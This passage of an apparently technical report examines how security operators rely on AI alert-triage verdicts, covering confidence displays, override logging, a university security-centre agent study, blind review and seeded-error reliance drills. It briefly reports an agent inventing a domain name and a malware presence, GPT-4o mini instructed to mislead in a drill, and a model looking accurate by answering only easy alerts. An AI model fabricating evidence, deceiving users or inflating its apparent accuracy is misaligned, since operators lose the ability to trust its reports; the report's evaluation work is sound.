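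The model's stated confidence can improve such decisions if the operator is more accurate than the model when the model's confidence is low. An operator may have this advantage because of information the model lacks, such as that maintenance staff are replacing a valve today. Zhang and colleagues tried to create such an advantage by hiding marital status, the most useful attribute, from the model in half the conditions and telling participants it was hidden. This made no significant difference to participants' final accuracy, but the model's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point without the attribute, so the participants' advantage was small.

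Before buying a confidence display, an evaluator can check whether unaided operators are more accurate than the model in any confidence band. If the model leads in all of them, the display is unlikely to raise accuracy. Giving operators an overall accuracy figure does not replace showing them the model's confidence in each case. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the model had historically been right about 76% of the time, but they reached only 50% accuracy after seeing its answers. If the model performed as usual on those questions, they would have done far better by accepting every answer. The paper's test statistics imply about 27 participants.

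Stated confidence is also useful when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If the confidence figures are well calibrated, an operator can use them to tell which "benign" verdicts are safe enough to close at their threshold, even without any information the model lacks. The income experiment couldn't show this benefit because both kinds of mistake were equally bad for participants.

### Confidence signals for security alerts

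*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, the paper with the postponed trial of students and practitioners, treats a missed network attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. This gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%, for escalating an alert. The paper simulated analysts by using a fixed escalation rule for each display, and ran the rules on two conventional classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest.

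| Display and assumed rule | Logistic regression: misses / false alarms | Random forest: misses / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| label only: escalate from 50% | 23,693 / 12,959 | 27,400 / 12,034 |
| raw confidence: escalate from 70% | 32,490 / 9,285 | 27,509 / 7,681 |
| calibrated confidence with advice: escalate from 9% | 2,286 / 20,396 | 77 / 18,007 |

The last rule cut the total cost by 83% for the logistic regression and 93% for the random forest. The reduction comes largely from lowering the threshold from 50% to 9%, which an organisation could do without showing operators any confidence figure. The table can't show whether a real analyst would escalate an alert marked "10% likely to be an attack".

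With raw confidence, misses rose by 37% for the logistic regression but by only 0.4% for the random forest, so the paper's claim of a substantial increase holds only for the logistic regression. The random forest's total cost fell slightly because there were fewer false alarms. The increase in misses comes from the assumption that analysts who see raw confidence wait for it to reach 70%.

The proposed display marks alerts between 45% and 55% as highly uncertain, and a safety rule escalates them even if they fall below the threshold. This rule would have no effect, because the threshold is 9% and every alert in that range is already far above it. The borderline alerts are those near 9%, which the display would label "low uncertainty". If a display marks borderline cases, the band should surround the threshold for action, not 50%.

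### Alarms that show graded likelihood

A two-state alarm is either on or off. A likelihood alarm, which Sorkin and colleagues studied in the 1980s, has several levels that reflect how probable the event is. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, 9 of the 108 flags were real. Suppose the system marked 28 of those flags "likely", 7 of them real, and the other 80 "possible", 2 of them real. A "likely" flag would then be real 25% of the time and a "possible" flag 2.5% of the time.

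The levels change what the operator should check only if the threshold lies between those two percentages. At the 2% threshold, the operator should check both kinds of flag. If a miss is only 20 times as bad as a needless check, the threshold is 4.8%. Checking only the "likely" flags then leads to 21 needless checks and 3 misses, which is as bad as 81 needless checks. Checking all the flags leads to 99 needless checks and 1 miss, which is as bad as 119.

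On a busy night, the levels also help the operator choose what to check first. An operator with time for only 28 checks would find 7 of the real events using the graded alarm, compared with 2.3 on average using a two-state alarm and no other clue.

Operators may come to treat "possible" as "ignore", which would lose 2 of the 9 flagged events at a cost ratio where they are worth checking. Dixon and colleagues found that operators respond slowly when false alarms are frequent. A graded alarm might also limit this problem, if operators who grow tired of "possible" flags still respond promptly to "likely" ones. An evaluator can test this by comparing response times for real events at the "likely" level with those under a two-state alarm.

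### When "uncertain" only returns the work

A model can also decline to decide, as ALARM does when its uncertainty score is high, and the case can then go to a person. Whether this saves work depends on how well the score separates right verdicts from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding more than half of the valid answers, even though the confidence signal was well calibrated.

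Out of 100 alerts, that leaves at most about 39 verdicts, 2 of them wrong. The operator gets back at least 61 alerts as "uncertain", and the model would have been right on 38 of those. This is still useful, because the 61 include 23 of the model's 25 errors, while 61 alerts chosen at random would include only about 15. To make this comparison, an evaluator needs the verdict the model would have given on each "uncertain" alert, so the system should record it even if the operator doesn't see it.

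Operators may still do no better on the returned alerts than they would without the model. The evaluator can compare their accuracy and time on these alerts with those of operators in the arm without a model. If both are the same, the model has sorted the queue but not helped investigate these alerts. If operators with the model take longer, they may be reading a page of inconclusive reasoning before they start on the logs.

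A specific reason for the doubt should help more than the label alone. An operator who reads "Uncertain: the web server's logs are missing from 02:00 to 03:00" knows where to look, or that the answer isn't available yet, while one who reads "Uncertain: 55%" knows only to do the investigation themselves.

A high rate of "uncertain" verdicts can also make a product look better than it is. A model that answers only the easiest 39 alerts in 100 can be 95% accurate on those and still leave operators 61 to investigate. An evaluator should therefore report the accuracy of the firm verdicts, the share of alerts that received one, and the time operators spent on the rest.

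## Measuring reliance and overrides in live operation

In a laboratory test, the evaluator picks the alerts and knows their true answers. In live operation, the alerts and the model keep changing, and nobody knows the true answer to most alerts when the operator closes them. An evaluator therefore needs a log of what each operator saw and did, and a separate way to check whether the verdict was right for at least a sample of alerts.

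### What to log for each alert

| Item | Details that are easy to leave out |
|---|---|
| verdict | the version of the model and of its prompt |
| explanation | the exact text on the screen, before anyone edited it |
| stated uncertainty | the number, phrase or highlighting as the operator saw it |
| evidence opened | links and logs, including searches in other programs |
| time | when the operator opened the alert, saw the verdict and decided, and any interruptions |
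| final decision | the operator's own verdict and the action they took, as separate entries |
| reason for an override | a short list of choices, such as "known local activity" or "action already taken" |
| later outcome | reopened alerts, confirmed incidents and review results, with dates |

The time analysts spend on an alert is hard to record accurately. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied a language-model agent in a university's security centre. Timing began when an analyst loaded a ticket (the centre's record of an alert) into the agent, and the recorded time included breaks and shift changes. Times ranged from 2.2 minutes to about five days. No system recorded when analysts started the tickets they handled by hand, so the researchers asked them how long such tickets usually took. One analyst's median was 20.6 minutes with the agent, compared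 with their own estimates of 8 minutes by hand for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. These figures don't show whether the agent saved that analyst any time. An organisation can avoid the problem by logging start times for every alert before it introduces a model.

The reason for an override matters because some overrides have nothing to do with distrust. In two of the university's tickets, the analyst agreed that the activity was malicious but deleted the recommended action because someone had already disabled the account or a system had already blocked the traffic. Without a recorded reason, both overrides would look like rejections of the model's advice.

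Operators may behave differently if managers can read a log of everything they open. In the university study, only the research team had access to the agent's logs.

### What a log can't show

When the correct answers are unknown, a log shows only how often operators agreed with the model, not whether the verdicts they overrode were right or wrong. The log also doesn't show whether an operator would have made the same decision without the model.

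Recording an answer as "accepted" can be misleading. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 answers from general-purpose chatbots, not monitoring systems, together with the message each user sent next. A language model labelled the replies, and in the 368,644 exchanges with something to check, users asked for evidence or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. The rest counted as accepting, which meant only that the user carried on without a visible objection. Some of these users may have checked the claim elsewhere, as a security analyst might in a separate log viewer. Users who dispute an answer may themselves be mistaken, so the amount of questioning doesn't measure how many errors people catch.

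### Fourteen months in a university security centre

The university study shows what an evaluator can and cannot learn from logs alone. Two doctoral students joined the centre as ordinary analysts and built an agent based on the work they were doing. The agent had read-only access and ran on models inside the university's network, mostly GLM-4.7-Flash. For each ticket, it gathered evidence and drafted the analyst's closing report.

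The fieldwork lasted about 14 months, and other analysts could use the agent during the last four months. Banstola and colleagues analysed the 108 tickets that six of these analysts ran through it between 29 April and 31 July 2026, comparing each draft with the report the analyst filed. Two researchers coded the tickets. After settling their definitions, they coded 78 of the tickets independently and agreed on 99% of the coding decisions (a kappa of 0.965).

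Analysts reused some or all of the draft's content in 98 tickets (91%), and kept its verdict in 72 (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%). The breakdown below is calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Agent's verdict | Closed as benign | Left uncertain | Closed as malicious | Recommendation deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
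| malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

The 67% makes analysts look more independent of the agent than they were, because 28 of the 36 verdicts they changed were "uncertain" and contained no conclusion to adopt. Analysts kept 60 of the 68 firm verdicts (88%), including all 38 "benign" ones. Of the 36 changes, 34 made the verdict less alarming and two made it more alarming. This pattern could mean that skilled analysts were correcting an overcautious agent, or that analysts were too quick to close tickets.

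The amount of text an analyst reused shows little about whether they agreed with the agent. The median similarity between a draft and the filed report was 96.7%. Analysts mostly took a draft nearly whole or wrote their own report. Even a report written from scratch scored about 50%, because both texts mentioned the same addresses and device names. When analysts deleted the recommendation, the median was still 94.2%, compared with 97.2% when they kept it. Those who deleted it were willing to file the agent's evidence under their own names but made the decision themselves.

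In 26 tickets, analysts also deleted the uncertainty the agent had stated, so anyone who reads those tickets later will see a firmer conclusion than the agent gave. The log should keep the agent's original text, because an evaluator who collects only closed tickets would overestimate the agent's stated confidence.

### Local base rates

Of the 26 "uncertain" verdicts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from the same detection rule. The rule fires when a device connects through a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use these tunnels, and one would be suspicious in many companies, but university students routinely set them up for their own projects. The analysts knew this, but the agent had no tool for finding it out.

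If the agent had been given the information that such tunnels are common on campus and had called those 15 tickets benign, analysts would have kept its verdict in 87 of 108 tickets, or 81% instead of 67%. The rate could have risen this much without any change in the analysts' trust or decisions. An evaluator should therefore break overrides down by detection rule before treating the overall rate as a sign of distrust.

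Local knowledge can also be wrong. Analysts may believe tunnels are harmless only because they have always closed those alerts, without anyone ever investigating a sample. An attacker who used a tunnel on that network would then be hard to detect.

In seven tickets, the agent called the activity malicious and the analyst called it benign. Only one was a clear error by the agent. A computer had contacted a legitimate address-lookup service that some malware also uses, and the alert linked to a page about one such program as background. The agent wrongly reported that this program was on the computer. The other six were matters of judgment. In four of them, a firewall had already blocked traffic that matched a known attack pattern, so the analyst closed the ticket as benign. A blocked attack is real but does no damage, so an evaluator has to decide whether the verdict describes the attempt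 or its outcome before counting either party as wrong.

### Screenshots as evidence

The agent's first version reported its lookups as text. Analysts were reluctant to use it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. Analysts normally attached screenshots to their own reports, so the researchers had the software capture an image of each source page. The model could only write text, so it could not have invented the images.

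Analysts used the agent on only three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on 105 afterwards, keeping at least one of its screenshots in 95 of the 105. Median text reuse rose from 50% to 96.7%, but that comparison is nearly worthless with only three earlier tickets. The rise in use is stronger evidence, and the researchers noticed the change in attitude as it happened. The prompts and the analysts on shift also changed during those months, among other things.

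A genuine screenshot proves that the lookup happened, but not that it was relevant to the alert. In the ticket with the clear error, the agent looked up the malware's fingerprint on a reputation site. An authentic screenshot of that page would have made a false conclusion look better supported. An attached screenshot also does not prove that the analyst studied it, since the analyst may have attached it only because the centre's reviewers expected to see one.

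There is better evidence that analysts did some checking. They added their own screenshots in 51 tickets and filled gaps in the agent's evidence by hand in 12. One analyst asked where a suspicious domain name had come from, and it turned out the agent had made it up. Calculating the share of fabrications that analysts caught would also require knowing how many they missed.

### How far the university's results reach

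Nobody independently checked whether the final decisions were correct, so the data can't support Banstola and colleagues' suggestion that their observations ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. The 38 accepted "benign" verdicts matter most for safety. Even if a second team had investigated all 38 and found no attack, the true error rate for such verdicts could be as high as about 9%, far above the 2% threshold for checking at a cost ratio of 50.

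Analysts chose whether to use the agent and for which tickets, so they may have picked the ones they expected it to handle well. Three people supplied 100 of the 108 tickets. The centre's managers also gave only experienced staff access, to reduce the chance that wrong information would go unnoticed. The people who built the agent also studied it, although they relied on logs and filed reports as well as their own notes.

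Other settings may encourage less caution. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* draws on interviews with 25 security practitioners, who attributed overreliance to human factors and described competitive pressure to adopt language models. An analyst whose employer expects them to use the model and close more tickets with it has less reason to be cautious than a volunteer testing a research prototype.

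### Relying on a model that gives no verdict

Operators can also rely on a model without asking it for a verdict. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The model was an ordinary chatbot with no access to the company's systems. A 2026 survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reports that 31% of the questions were about understanding or writing commands and 22% were about writing or editing text. A typical question might be what a line of code found on a customer's computer does.

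Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves. That matches what the analysts asked for, but an analyst can rely on the model without getting a verdict from it. For example, an analyst might ask what a command does and close the alert because the answer describes a routine update. If the answer is wrong, the decision probably is too. The study aimed to describe analysts' behaviour and did not evaluate the model's answers, so it can't show how often wrong answers led to wrong decisions. Participation was also voluntary in this study, and a few people asked a large share of the questions.

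*AI cybersecurity study*, a report from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a planned follow-up with two years of data that will compare analysts' accounts of their experience against the logs. To measure reliance, the follow-up would also need to link each question to the alert the analyst was working on and to what that alert turned out to be.

### Predicting a wrong response from behaviour

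If operators behave differently before a mistake, logs might help locate mistakes. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Managing the unexpected* with a simulated formaldehyde plant. Ninety-two people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, dealt with three faults, the hardest of which set off a flood of alarms. One of the four groups had an AI system that detected faults early and suggested what to do. The researchers used the simulator's logs from 87 participants to predict whether each person would regain control of the plant.

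A Bayesian network, which models how variables depend on one another, correctly predicted whether an attempt succeeded 89.5% of the time, and a logistic regression did so 86% of the time. Always predicting success would have been right about 72% of the time, because that is the share of attempts that succeeded. The network's estimates for each fault suggest that predicting failure on the hardest fault and success on the other two would have been right about 82% of the time. Data on the operators' behaviour therefore improved accuracy by perhaps seven percentage points over knowing only the fault.

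The number of alarms was the network's strongest predictor of failure, but it is partly a result of failure, because alarms multiply when an operator is losing control. Reaction time did not help predict failure. In the logistic regression, people who opened more of the plant's displays failed less often, other things being equal. The same might be true of analysts who open more logs during alert triage, but an evaluator would have to test this, because analysts may also open many logs when they are lost.

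The simulator had a known outcome for every attempt, which a live control room often lacks. The model also predicted whether the plant recovered, not whether the operator followed good advice or rejected bad advice. In live monitoring, such a model can sensibly be used to choose which decisions to review, but it can't replace the review.

### Blind second review

The most direct way to learn the correct verdicts is to have experts reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts. The sample must include alerts where operators accepted the model's verdict. Reviews of overridden hospital alerts can show how many overrides were justified, but they miss the errors that operators accepted.

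Suppose a model returns 1,000 "benign" verdicts in a month, and operators accept 950 and override 50. Reviewers investigate all 50 overrides and find 10 real attacks. They also investigate a random 190 of the accepted verdicts, one in five, and find 2 more. That suggests about 10 attacks among all 950, so operators caught 10 of roughly 20 wrong verdicts, or about 50%. Reviewing only the overrides would not have revealed any of the attacks that operators missed.

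The estimate is rough, because finding 2 attacks in a one-in-five sample is consistent with a total of 2 to about 33, which puts the catch rate between 23% and 83%. Reviewers can narrow the range without more work by sampling more heavily where errors are likely, such as among dismissals that followed an empty log search. If they investigate one in two of those and one in twenty of the rest, each attack they find in the first group counts as 2 in the total, and each one in the second counts as 20. A model like the one by Amazu and colleagues could help them choose the groups.

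Reviewers should not see the model's verdict or the operator's decision. Removing those two entries from the ticket isn't enough, because the report may also contain the model's argument. In the university centre, 91% of the filed reports contained text the agent had written. Reviewers should instead start from the original alert and the raw logs, and at least some alerts should go to two reviewers to measure how often they disagree. The review has to happen before the organisation deletes the logs.

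Later events can also help show whether an operator's verdict was right. If an investigation in June traces a break-in to an alert that someone closed as benign in March, that verdict was wrong. But an alert with no known consequences may still have been an attack that nobody discovered, so it shouldn't be counted as benign just because no incident has come to light.

### Withholding the verdict on some alerts

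Blind review shows how many wrong verdicts operators accepted, but not how many of those alerts they would have closed without seeing the verdict. Evaluators can estimate this by having the system hide the verdict on a small random share of alerts, perhaps 5%, while still recording it. Suppose operators close 96% of the alerts the model calls benign when they can see the verdict, and 85% when they can't. Showing the verdict then leads to 11 extra closures per 100 of these alerts. Blind review of both groups can show whether the extra closures avoided needless checks or missed real attacks.

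Random selection also avoids a weakness of the university study, where analysts chose which tickets the agent saw, and it keeps a record of how well operators work unaided. Towards the end of that study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the agent). Once everyone works that way, an organisation has no baseline and gets no warning if operators' own skills decline.

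When the system withholds the model's verdict, an operator may miss an attack the model had found. The system can reduce this risk by showing the verdict after the operator records a decision but before it takes effect. The operator can then change their mind, and the system can record the first and final answers needed for RAIR and RSR. The system should not withhold verdicts on alerts that need a response within seconds.

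### Seeded errors and reliance drills

Real errors may be too rare to study even with a good review programme. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose drills in which the organisation secretly adds a mistake to the AI's advice, and the person passes if they notice and reject it. They compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. The mistake can come from a human editor or from the model. In the paper's demonstration, GPT-4o mini was instructed to mislead the user and gave a wrong answer to a question about a heart condition, with a convincing reason.

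Hunter and colleagues set out five steps: decide what kind of mistake to insert, assess the risk, run the drill, look for any harm it caused, and correct overreliance. In their example, a doctor sends patients emails drafted by an AI. About one draft in a thousand would contain a medical error, and the system would stop the doctor from sending it.

For alert triage, the safest material is a past attack whose true answer the organisation already knows. The evaluator replays it in the queue with fresh times and addresses, and attaches a wrong "benign" verdict. Nobody should put a false verdict on a live alert that might be real. Several safeguards from the proposal carry over:

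- The system intercepts the operator's decision, so a failed drill changes nothing on the real network.
- A supervisor keeps drills away from emergencies, and operators can suspend them when the risk is too high.
- Where any false advice would be too dangerous, as in nuclear command, drills take place only in a training environment.
- Operators learn the result and its purpose in a debriefing afterwards.
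- Someone watches for side effects, including anxiety, excessive suspicion of the model, and staff who switch to AI tools the organisation doesn't monitor.

If operators catch 8 of 20 seeded errors, the catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 64%. The lower limit is the true rate at which 8 or more catches would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 8 or fewer would. The organisation can conclude that its operators don't reliably catch most errors, but it can't tell whether they catch 25% or more than half. If they catch 12 of 20 in the next quarter, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

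A margin of 10 points either way would take about 92 seeded errors, or 92,000 alerts at one error per thousand. An operator who handles 100 alerts a shift would see a seeded error about once every ten shifts, so the results are informative about a team over several months but not very informative about one person. Hunter and colleagues would flag a person who fails one of these drills as potentially overreliant, but one decision is weak evidence for that. The interval is also too narrow if the 20 errors are all variations on the same missed web scan.

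The 40% rejection rate is hard to interpret without two comparisons. First, operators should also receive replayed alerts with correct verdicts, in the same format. If they reject 38% of those too, they are hardly distinguishing wrong verdicts from correct ones. The second comparison is with operators who see the same attacks without a verdict. Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. A failed drill can't establish overreliance by itself, because the operator might have missed the attack without the advice.

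Errors seeded in drills may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. A model instructed to deceive will probably produce different arguments from one that has misinterpreted an empty search. Copying errors the product has made reduces this problem. Drills also need some cases wrongly labeled "malicious", or operators may learn to escalate everything.

Nobody has yet shown that drills improve reliance in live monitoring. The proposal describes a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer questions alone, with AI help, or with AI help and one or two drills, but it reports no results. For most organisations, blind review is a better starting point because it deceives no one and adds no risk to the live queue.

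### Changes over time

Operators' first experiences with a model may have lasting effects. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) describes an experiment in which people triaged simulated alerts with an AI's advice. Those who got misleading advice early on kept overriding the AI even after it improved, while those who first got a run of correct advice came to accept it almost automatically. The result is plausible, but the paper gives no number of participants or effect sizes. It also states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear why only some people got misleading advice early on. An organisation can look for this pattern in its own logs by comparing operators who happened to get good advice in their first few weeks with those who got bad advice.

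A model update can make what operators have learned about the model's errors out of date. Suppose a model makes 50 errors a month, 40 of them on web scans, where operators know to be careful and catch 60%. They catch 20% of the other 10, so in total they catch 26 errors and miss 24. After an update, the model makes only 30 errors, but 25 are on other kinds of alert. If operators keep their old habits, they catch 8 and miss 22, almost as many as before, even though the model makes 40% fewer errors. Running the old and new versions on the same past alerts before the switch would show where the errors have moved, so that operators can be told.

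Some changes in the log after an update come from presentation alone. Partway through the university study, the researchers revised the agent's standard prompt, which changed the layout of its reports but not its reasoning or tools. Median text reuse was 70% under the original prompt, 94% under the revised one and 98% under prompts that analysts wrote themselves. Different analysts used the prompts at different times, so the layout may not explain the whole gap. Still, a manager who saw only the rising figure might have thought the agent's judgment had improved.

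Operators will probably override the model more often after a conspicuous failure, such as a break-in that it called benign. The evaluator should compare their rejection rates for right verdicts and for wrong ones before and after the failure. If they now reject 30% of wrong verdicts instead of 20%, and still reject 5% of right ones, they have become better at spotting the model's errors, not just more suspicious. The comparison needs reviewed alerts from both periods, so the random sampling has to be running before the failure.

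A comparison of overrides before and after a failure should also follow the same operators throughout. In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, a user who had just questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. Within individual conversations, the difference almost disappeared, because most of it came from users being more sceptical throughout some conversations than others. Similarly, if a monitoring team's more sceptical members happened to work the shifts after the failure, their overrides could look like lost trust even though no one had changed their mind.

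## Correcting overreliance and underreliance

Fixing one problem with how operators rely on the model can make another worse. Operators may accept too many or too few of the model's verdicts, or they may accept a sensible number but choose the wrong ones. The model may also be so much weaker or stronger than the operators that combining their judgments brings no benefit.

| Result of the test | Fault | Remedies to try first |
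|---|---|---|
| Operators tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, but accept more or fewer than the costs of mistakes justify | overall level of acceptance | an explicit threshold for checking; targets and bonuses that match those costs |
| Operators accept wrong verdicts about as often as right ones | discrimination | links to evidence; practice on the model's typical errors |
| Even an ideal combination would barely beat the operators alone | model too weak | repair the model or withdraw it |
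| Even an ideal combination would barely beat the model alone | model too strong for case-by-case review | automatic handling of some alerts, with audits |

In the earlier example of 200 decisions, the operators' main fault was poor discrimination.

### Why a general warning can fail

Suppose a manager puts a banner above every verdict saying that the AI makes mistakes. The operators in the example then switch to the model's answer a third less often, whether that answer is right or wrong.

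| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right verdicts | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Switches to wrong verdicts | 24 of 36 | 16 of 36 |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| RSR | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 80% | 67% |
| Right decisions | 132 (0.66) | 130 (0.65) |

The warning prevents 8 bad switches and 10 good ones, so accuracy falls slightly. An evaluator who reported only overreliance would call the warning a success. Even d′ for all decisions rises, from 0.23 to 0.36, although operators are no better at choosing when to switch. It rises because they keep more of their first answers, which discriminated better.

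The warning is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong verdict does more than 1.25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is usually true of "benign" verdicts, where accepting a wrong one means missing an attack. For "malicious" verdicts, rejecting a right one does more harm, so a banner on every verdict helps with "benign" verdicts but hurts with "malicious" ones. The balance also depends on the model's error rate. If the model were wrong on 5% of alerts instead of 30%, the same warning would stop operators from switching to a right verdict about ten times for every time it stopped them from switching to a wrong one.

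Operators on the same team may also need opposite corrections. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied experts who marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings with an AI's help. By the researchers' measure, the median expert adopted about 46% of the AI's signal, but individual adoption ranged from 10% to 78%. Urging everyone to be more sceptical would be wrong for those who already ignored most of the AI's marks.

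### Requiring an answer or a check first

Sequential tests ask operators for their own answer before showing them the model's verdict, and this step can also reduce overreliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such cognitive forcing designs reduced overreliance significantly more than showing explanations did. But there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked it. The designs also gave more help to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. A team's average could therefore hide operators whom the design doesn't help.

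A later test is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Before judging each draft, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

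The paper concludes that questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But the group given these questions did significantly better only than the group given what-if questions, which overrelied the most. No group differed significantly from the control group. A regression in the same paper contradicts the raw results. It links the assumptions questions to less accurate reviews than in the control group, and drafts with errors to better performance, although participants did worse on those drafts. The researchers may therefore have coded the outcome backwards. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful.

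Other results are mixed too. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing designs made people more inclined to accept automated advice uncritically. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions from the AI made people more likely to follow its correct suggestions and less likely to follow its wrong ones. The content of the question probably matters. Asking "Which logs did the search cover, and for how long?" directs an operator to a likely fault in a "benign" verdict, unlike a general question such as "Are you sure?"

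### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) is the most useful comparison of ways to correct reliance on language models. The 400 participants each answered two logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers showed right and wrong advice on the logic questions equally often.

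One group saw plain advice. The second saw the advice with an added sentence reminding people to verify the information. The third saw it with highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table gives the results for the logic questions, with d′ calculated from the paper's figures.

| Advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ for disagreements |
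|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| with the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced switching to wrong advice. Switching to right advice also fell, though not significantly, and neither intervention significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong switches. Bo and colleagues conclude that the interventions generally reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between plain advice and any of the interventions.

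Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio. However, that result (p = 0.04) is one of twelve such comparisons in the paper, and the disclaimer had no such effect on the bean estimates. The disclaimer was the same for right and wrong advice, so it could help only by prompting people to check. Participants could check a logical argument by reading it, but they couldn't count hidden beans. That may explain the difference, or the result may be chance. Bo and colleagues also expect a permanent disclaimer to lose its effect as people get used to it.

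In the bean estimates, leaving out the final figure had the same problem as the general warning, because it reduced reliance on useful advice as well as bad advice. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, reliance fell from 85% to 57% for bad advice and from 91% to 67% for useful advice.

### Disclosing the model's limitations

Briefing people on a model's weaknesses is easy, but there is little evidence that it changes how they judge individual cases. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) showed 418 UK adults an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the image regions that had influenced the result. Beforehand, four groups saw either no examples, confident examples, unconfident examples or both kinds. A fifth group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating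 or blurring an image could greatly change the assessment.

Only this disclosure of limitations made a difference compared with seeing no examples, and the effect was inconsistent. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, it changed, on three of six measures of the AI's performance, how closely trust in individual assessments matched that performance. It had no such effect when trust was measured with a general questionnaire. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

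The set of cases that participants saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, compared with about 3% for the briefing. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed differences in the AI's quality. But the way calibration is measured produces some of this gap. If everyone reported 70% trust, participants would look well calibrated if the AI got 70% of their cases right and badly calibrated if it got 50% right, even if nobody had noticed a difference. The case sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

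The participants were members of the public who rated their trust but did not decide what to do about a lesion, so the study can't show an effect on reliance. An alert team could run a more direct test by telling half its operators about a specific weakness in the model, such as wrongly dismissing alerts when a log search returns nothing. If the briefing works, those operators should reject more wrong verdicts of that kind than the other half, and accept about as many correct verdicts on other alerts.

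### Practice with known errors

Operators who practice on past alerts can see the model fail and learn the correct answer immediately. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found initial evidence that people can adjust their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few rounds when they receive this kind of feedback. The paper also argues that adjusting should be harder without feedback, which operators often don't get at work.

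Operators benefit more from learning where a model fails than from learning how often it fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool for generating diagrams, with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used it less. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Practice that reveals only the error rate may therefore work like a general warning, changing how often operators accept the model's verdicts but not which ones they accept.

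A pattern that operators can recognise helps far more. In the 200-decision example, following the model only when its log search had returned records would raise the number of correct decisions from 132 to 152.

Teaching operators to recognize patterns in a model's errors is difficult. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports that an earlier training method failed when researchers applied it to language models. It proposes measuring how well people can predict the model's errors after training, instead of only the accuracy of the person and model together. An evaluator can use both measures, and should conclude that the training failed if operators still can't predict errors after practice. If they can but still accept wrong verdicts, the cause may be time pressure or the effort of overriding.

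The practice set should contain real errors from the current version of the model, along with correct verdicts that look similar. If every practice verdict that follows an empty search is wrong, operators will learn to reject all such verdicts, including correct ones. Errors seeded in the live queue can later show whether operators still apply what they learned.

### Restoring trust after an error

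Underreliance sometimes begins with one conspicuous mistake by the model. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a model's answers to 20 trivia questions, including a wrong answer to the third. Each participant got one of three remedies: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control.

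Trust fell at once and recovered much more slowly than people's ratings of how reliable the answers were. The three remedies did equally well. Because every participant received one of them, the experiment can't show whether any was better than doing nothing.

The initial loss of trust was partly reasonable, because after three answers the model had been right two times out of three. If it made no other errors, it had been right 19 times out of 20 by the end. Participants' continued distrust is harder to justify, but the study measured ratings, so it doesn't show how many right answers they would have rejected.

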